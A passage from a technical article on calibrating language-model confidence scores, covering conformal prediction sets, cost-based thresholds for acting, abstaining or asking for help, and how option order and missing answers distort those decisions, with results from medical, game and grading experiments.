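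| Qwen, one-option sets | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 83.8% | 70.8% |
| After temperature scaling | 86.7% | 78.1% |

Sets that contained every option offset the shortfall because they always include the right answer, but they rule nothing out. After temperature scaling, a quarter of Qwen's English sets and 40% of its Arabic sets were of this kind. A robot that acted on the Arabic one-option sets would be wrong more than a fifth of the time, although the stated error rate was 10%. Kumar and colleagues had found that one-option sets came close to the 90% target in most subjects, so the shortfall depends on the model and the questions.

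Coverage also varied by subject in the medical test, from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) point out in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee the target coverage for every individual question from a limited number of examples. A developer can instead aim for the target within named groups of questions, which requires enough labelled examples from each group.

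Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix was unchanged. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never exceeded the limit. The levels were based on the model's own confidence, which exaggerated the problem somewhat. When they were based on another model's confidence, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 31% of trials with the single threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

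With their full method, which guarantees the limit for all groups at once, Qwen3-4B answered only 48% of the questions in the original mix, compared with 85% under a single threshold.

### When no candidate is right

When the options are sampled from the model, some lists will not contain a right answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that this also happens among the calibration questions. If a share $m$ of all questions has no right answer among the options, coverage cannot exceed $1 - m$, even if the prediction set includes every option.

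A developer might leave those questions out of the calibration data. The guarantee then applies only to questions whose list contains a right answer, and the overall guarantee weakens to

$$P(\text{set contains a right answer}) \ge (1 - m)(1 - \alpha)$$

If 15% of the option lists lack a right answer and the target error rate is 10%, the prediction set contains the right answer for 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, of questions. The system would still be advertised as 90% reliable if nobody counted the lists without a right answer.

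KnowNo's extra option, "an option not listed here", formally solves the problem because it becomes the right label whenever all four plans are wrong. But the prediction sets must then include that option often enough to meet the coverage target, and models tend to give such options too little probability. Suppose the plans are all wrong in 20% of the calibration scenarios and the model gives the extra option only 0.02 in each of them. To reach 90% coverage, the cutoff has to drop to 0.02. The set for the capitals question would then include even Perth, at 0.03, and the system would ask for help almost all the time.

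Lists with several right answers create a milder problem. KnowNo calibrates on whichever acceptable option has the highest probability, so the prediction set is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable option. But the set can include two wordings of the same plan, and the robot would ask a person to choose between identical actions. Merging paraphrases before calibration would prevent these requests.

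### Asking again with fewer options

A prediction set can also serve as a shorter list for a second attempt. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, remove the options outside the set, give the remaining ones new letters starting from A, and ask the model again. If the set is empty, has one option or has all of them, the first answer stands. They tested three small open-weight models with a coverage target of 95%. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning:

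| Test and number of options | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 4 | 64.0 → 63.8% | 70.3 → 69.1% | 67.6 → 67.7% |
| MMLU, 15 | 52.0 → 54.1% | 53.5 → 58.1% | 50.8 → 50.6% |
| ToolAlpaca (choosing a software tool), 15 | 81.4 → 87.9% | 86.0 → 89.3% | 88.0 → 88.6% |

Pruning helped mainly with long lists. With four options, the gain from a shorter list did not make up for the right answers that pruning removed. Most open-question methods list only a handful of candidates, so they would probably gain little from pruning. The remaining options also got new letters, which may account for some of the changed answers.

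The 95% guarantee applies to the pruned list, not to the answer the model then picks from it. A developer who wants a second prediction set from the shorter list needs to calibrate the second round separately. Two rounds that each drop the right answer up to 5% of the time can drop it up to 10% of the time in total.

Smaller sets make the second question easier, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a small network to replace the letter probability as the score. For Gemma 2 9B on four-option MMLU questions, this reduced the average set from 2.94 to 2.40 options, while coverage fell from 95.2% to 94.2%. Kiyani and colleagues instead keep the score and let the cutoff vary with the question, which also gave smaller sets on multiple-choice questions. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports only modest gains on MMLU. On the marketing questions,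 for example, the sets shrank from 2.87 to 2.75 options.

A smaller average does not necessarily mean fewer requests for help. A robot has to ask whether two options remain or four. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, therefore designed a score around this objective:

$$\min_C \; P(|C(x)| > 1) + \lambda\, E\,|C(x)|$$

The first term is the chance that more than one option remains, and $\lambda$ sets how much the average size counts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with 95% coverage:

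| Method | Average set size | More than one option left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Combined objective | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| Only the first term ($\lambda = 0$) | 2.63 | 54.4% |

With $\lambda = 0$, the method keeps either the top option alone or all four, so the person gets no help narrowing the choice. Even then, the system would have to ask for help on more than half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B gets too many MMLU questions wrong to reach 95% coverage without frequent help, and a more accurate model would need far less help. The better objective still avoided about one in eight requests, with almost no increase in set size.

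## Using the confidence to answer, abstain or ask for help

Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the developer is willing to accept. A developer who has a better idea of how harmful a mistake would be can use that to set a single threshold instead. The system acts when the confidence score is above the threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

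Suppose a right act gains $G$, a wrong act loses $L$, and doing nothing has no gain or loss. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting is worth on average

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The confidence threshold for acting is 0.5 when the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a correct action, 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) traces the idea of refusing doubtful cases to the "reject option" that Chow described in 1970.

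The option of asking for help changes the threshold. If a person always knows the right answer and asking costs $c$, then asking is worth $G - c$, and acting alone is better only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L+G}$$

With $G = 1$, $L = 9$ and $c = 0.5$, the option to ask for help raises the threshold for answering from 0.90 to 0.95. Asking has a net gain of 0.5, so the system should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.95 and never simply abstain. If $c > G$, the system should never ask, and the threshold returns to 0.90.

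Both formulas treat the score as a true probability, so a developer has to recalibrate a badly calibrated score first.

### When reordering changes the decision

Take the earlier model that prefers A to B by 0.7 to 0.3, and assume that its beliefs are accurate probabilities. With $G = 1$ and $L = 9$, the system acts above 0.9:

| Belief in the answer | Score at A | Score at B | Decision | Average value of acting |
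|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | acts in both orders | +0.70 |
| 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.83 | acts only when the answer is at A | +0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.71 | acts only when the answer is at A | −0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | abstains in both orders | −2.00 |

For every belief between about 0.79 and 0.95, the option order determines whether the system acts, even though the order adds no information about the question. In one order, the system misses a small gain by not acting at a belief of 0.92, and in the other, it acts at 0.85 despite an expected loss.

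Plain averaging over the two orders doesn't fully fix this, because it pulls scores towards an even split. The belief of 0.92 becomes 0.898, just below the threshold, so the system would abstain in both orders when it should act.

### Medical questions with no right answer

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA and asked for a stated confidence with each answer. To measure the mistakes that a threshold would let through, they counted unsafe confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. They then made two changes. One added a warning to the prompt, the strongest version being that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis". The other replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", in a random position.

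| Model | Unsafe errors, original | Unsafe errors, strongest warning | Unsafe errors, right option replaced | Chose "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 13.0% | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2% | 21.2% | 82.8% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 76.0% | 23.8% |

The warnings in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' study left the medical facts unchanged and accuracy moved by less than 2.5 points, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to become less confident. Their conclusion from the warnings that models fail to take in uncertainty therefore seems too harsh.

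Replacing the right option is a much better test, and GPT-5's result shows why choices and confidence need to be measured separately. GPT-5 chose the safe option only half as often as GPT-4o did, but its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have withheld about 77% of its wrong answers, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The same threshold would probably withhold many of GPT-5's right answers to the original questions, where its average confidence was barely above 0.8.

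The wording of the safe option may exaggerate the failures. The questions contained enough information and lacked only the right answer, so a model could reasonably reject a claim that the information was insufficient. The Llama figures also need some caution, because the paper gives 79.8% as the share of questions on which Llama chose any wrong option, and that share can't be lower than the share it got wrong with high confidence.

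Newer models did better in Afrasyab (2026), *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. The replacement option there was "None of the other answers is correct", and the prompt told the models that such an option might be the best choice. Each test used the same 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams:

| Model | Accuracy, original → shuffled | Chose a wrong option, right one removed |
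|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 → 92% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 → 98% | 12% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 → 95% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 → 96% | 6% |

Shuffling the options turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, on only two to four questions per model, so a developer who tested only option order would have passed all four models. When the right answer was removed, the models still picked a wrong option 6% to 18% of the time, and 25% to 41% of the time on 200 MedMCQA questions. Afrasyab recorded only the models' choices, so we don't know how many of these mistakes a confidence threshold would have caught.

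### Abstaining when the orders disagree

Another medical project uses the order effect itself as a reason to abstain. The method in *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) works on multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. The language model answers each question once per rotation of the options, and the software records the logit of every letter.
2. The software fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the scores as a blend of several overlapping bell curves, to the way an option's scores vary across the orders.
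3. For each option, it estimates the probability that most orders would select it, and separately how inconsistent the orders are about it.
4. The system abstains if the inconsistency $P_{\text{incon}}(x, c)$ of any option $c$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\max_c P_{\text{incon}}(x, c) \ge t$$

The mixture can be fitted without knowing the right answers, and one fitted on MMLU can be reused on medical questions. The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GLM-4. On medical data, the method was consistently better than existing methods at deciding when to abstain, and its answers were about as accurate.

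The published code compares it with much simpler rules, such as abstaining whenever the rotations don't all give the same answer. It reports accuracy on the questions the system answers and an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of errors caught. Neither measure includes the costs $L$ and $G$, and the accuracy means little without the share of questions answered. Any rule based on disagreement would miss mistakes that the model repeats in every order.

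Systems that already take several samples per question can change the option order between samples without running the model more times. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how Medprompt, a prompting method for medical questions, does this so that no single order can bias the vote.

### Handing doubtful decisions to a slower model

A system can also ask a stronger model for help. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested this in the shooting game Doom. A small decision model chose the next command from a list that included attacking an enemy, collecting an item and opening a door. It handed its least confident decisions to a slower model that reasons first. A rule-based program supplied the right answers for 600 test questions.

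Five of the small models had accuracies between 0.54 and 0.60, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The last column shows how much accuracy the system gained by handing over the least confident 30% of decisions instead of a random 30%, with the options in the game's usual order:

| Model | Accuracy, usual order → shuffled | AUROC, usual order → shuffled | Gain over random handover |
|---|---|---|---|
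| Laya, base version | 0.56 → 0.49 | 0.89 → 0.72 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.69 | +0.05 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.68 | – |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.52 | −0.02 |

Kev 9B was the most accurate model, but its confidence was useless for deciding when to ask for help. With the base version of Laya, handing over 30% of decisions raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75. The slower model scored 0.69 when it answered everything, and the difference between 0.75 and 0.69 could be due to chance.

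About half of this gain depended on the order of the options. The game always lists enemies first, then items, doors and the exit, and the right answer was the first option in 41% of the questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, the gain for Laya fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Those figures are somewhat inflated because Bailo chose the model and the 30% rate on the test questions. With both chosen on separate games, the gain was 0.13 in the usual order and 0.08 with shuffling.

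Laya's high AUROC also depends on the mix of situations in the test. Its confidence was high in fights, where it was nearly always right, and low at exits, where it was always wrong. Among questions with the same kind of right answer, such as all those where the right command was to leave, its AUROC was only 0.52. Its confidence is helpful as long as the system meets a similar mix of situations, but in a game made up entirely of fights, it would probably do little to identify the mistakes.

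Help also has to arrive in time. Bailo ran 33 live games, in which the slower model's plans were often based on information that was 9 to 29 seconds old, and no version reached the exit. When a fixed instruction to explore replaced the slower model, the player covered about as much of the map but died more often, though with three games per version the difference in deaths could be chance.

### A threshold that missed its target

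Nandakishore tested the typed-decisions version of Laya on 2,000 office decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice or how severe a security incident is. Another language model supplied the reference answers, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

Laya was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.77. The temperatures supplied with the model flattened its probabilities when they needed sharpening. Replacing them with a single fitted temperature of 0.47 lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.204 to 0.037 on held-out decisions. Recalibration also changes the effect of a fixed confidence threshold. With the original scores, 19% of decisions passed a threshold of 0.70, and 99.5% of those were correct. With the recalibrated scores, 67% passed, and 86% of those were correct.

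Nandakishore fixed the procedure in advance. He used half of the decisions to fit a calibration curve and then find the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. That threshold was 0.70, at which 9.2% were wrong. On the other half, 14.0% of the decisions accepted at that threshold were wrong.

The held-out decisions weren't harder. The calibration curve was flexible enough to fit the quirks of the first half, and the threshold was then chosen on those same decisions, which made it look safer than it was. A later analysis found two rules that came much closer to the target:

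| Rule | Threshold | Held-out error | Decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.70 | 14.0% | 67% |
| One temperature instead of a flexible curve | 0.75 | 10.0% | 60% |
| Upper confidence limit on the error must be below 10% | 0.80 | 10.1% | 53% |

Even a 10% error rate may be too high. If a mistake costs nine times what a right act gains, accepting decisions with 10% errors only breaks even, so the system might as well never act. The cost formula sets a minimum of 90% for each decision, and the accepted decisions as a group should do clearly better. Nandakishore's held-out accuracies give the following values with $G = 1$ and $L = 9$:

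| Most confident share accepted | Accuracy | Value per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.4% | −136 |
| 75% | 83.9% | −46 |
| 50% | 90.8% | +4 |
| 25% | 97.6% | +19 |

Decisions accepted at the original threshold were 6.5 points more accurate than a random selection of the same size. At these costs, using that threshold would still have lost about 27 units per 100 decisions.

Reordering the options changed 6.75% of the choices in a test of 300 decisions, each shown in four random orders. Missing evidence had a far larger effect. When Nandakishore deleted the message thread from customer-service cases, accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 0.11, about a quarter as much as it should have.

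The threshold also didn't carry over to a new task. Nandakishore wrote 120 claims about invented documents from the same four fields and asked Laya whether each document supported its claim. Accuracy was 62%, AUROC was 0.59, and no threshold kept errors at or below 10% while accepting any decisions.

### Grades that depend on the order of the scores

Some systems act on a grade that a language model gives a piece of work. The model picks the grade from a rubric, which describes what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that picking a score this way is answering a multiple-choice question with the scores as options. They gave six open-weight models a five-point rubric in ten different orders. Each score appeared in each position twice, so an unbiased model would choose each position 20% of the time.

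| Summaries of news articles | Chose the first place | Chose the last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The researchers then ranked four responses to the same prompt, first by their grades in the usual order and then by their average grades across all ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, it changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because repeated grading in the usual order gives nearly the same whole number each time, which can leave responses tied. Still, a system that releases only work graded 4 or higher could make different decisions if the rubric's order changes.

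Telling the models to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over a few random orders is simple and works about as well as using a carefully balanced set. In the models that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with human graders about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. If the model grades several criteria in one reply, the order of the criteria also matters. It changed the average grade for one criterion by as much as 0.8 points.

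A harm classifier that picks a severity level from a list is also answering a multiple-choice question, so its developers should test it for option order and wording effects too. In a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a letter preference could make a model look safer than it is. A model that avoids D would lose points on every question whose right answer is D, and rotating the options would reveal the knowledge that the original score missed.

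### Useful ranking and rare mistakes

A biased confidence score can still be useful for ranking cases. Fazla and colleagues also compared eight confidence scores on their medical images. The letter probability was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones in 11 of their 12 models, even though several of the other scores needed ten samples per question. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its AUROC was 0.720, compared with 0.675 for the next best score. But it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.205 for that model and 0.531 for MedGemma-27B. Fazla and colleagues recommend choosing a score by how well it ranks cases if the system will use it to abstain, and by how well it is calibrated if clinicians will see the number.

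The argument against using confidence this way is that a good average can hide the mistakes that matter most. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's confidence scores worked best on MRI questions, where it got 69% right. They were least helpful on endoscopy and tissue images, where its accuracy was 32% to 34% and no score had an AUROC above about 0.60. Laya had a similar problem with security incidents, where 14.7% of the decisions above the threshold were wrong. In one, it rated the severity as 3 with a confidence of 1.0 when the right answer was 4.

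Average calibration can't detect a rare kind of mistake. Suppose 50 of 10,000 decisions involve a dangerous drug combination. If the model gets all 50 wrong instead of all 50 right, ECE changes by at most 0.005. But if each mistake does a thousand times as much harm as a correct decision does good, those 50 decisions matter more than all the others together.

A biased score is good enough for deciding which cases a person should check first, because ranking a case wrongly does little harm if someone will eventually see it. It is weak grounds for letting a system act alone when one mistake would be very harmful. At a threshold of 0.99, a developer would need about 300 accepted decisions without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If dangerous cases come up once in 200 decisions, collecting 300 of them takes about 60,000 decisions.

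### Checks before use

Each of these worries has a test that a developer can run on the exact model version and prompt:

| Worry | Check |
|---|---|
| Option order changes the decision | Run the same cases in every rotation, repeat one order for comparison, and count how often the score crosses the threshold |
| The ranking depends on a fixed order or a particular mix of cases | Measure AUROC with shuffled options, both overall and within each kind of case |
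| The threshold looks safer than it is | Fit the calibration on one set of cases, choose the threshold on a second and measure errors on a third |
| The right answer is missing | Remove it from some lists and count the wrong answers above the threshold |
| Key evidence is missing | Delete it and count how many scores stay above the threshold |
| A rare mistake is very costly | Test that kind of case separately, and leave it to a person if there are too few examples |
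| The model repeats a mistake in every order | Have people check a sample of its most confident answers |
| Help is slow or unreliable | Measure accuracy and delay with the person or model that will actually give it |

Most of these checks need someone to judge which answers were right, and another language model may be too lenient. In a second experiment, Afrasyab deleted the last half of the user's final message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether models' replies allowed for the missing information. In a sample of 50 replies, four language models acting as judges approved 66% to 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. Even when all four judges approved a reply, that clinician agreed only 74% of the time. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it judged the replies, but near the bottom when the other models judged them. A threshold chosen from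 lenient labels would be too low, so people should label at least some of the cases, and a model shouldn't judge its own answers.
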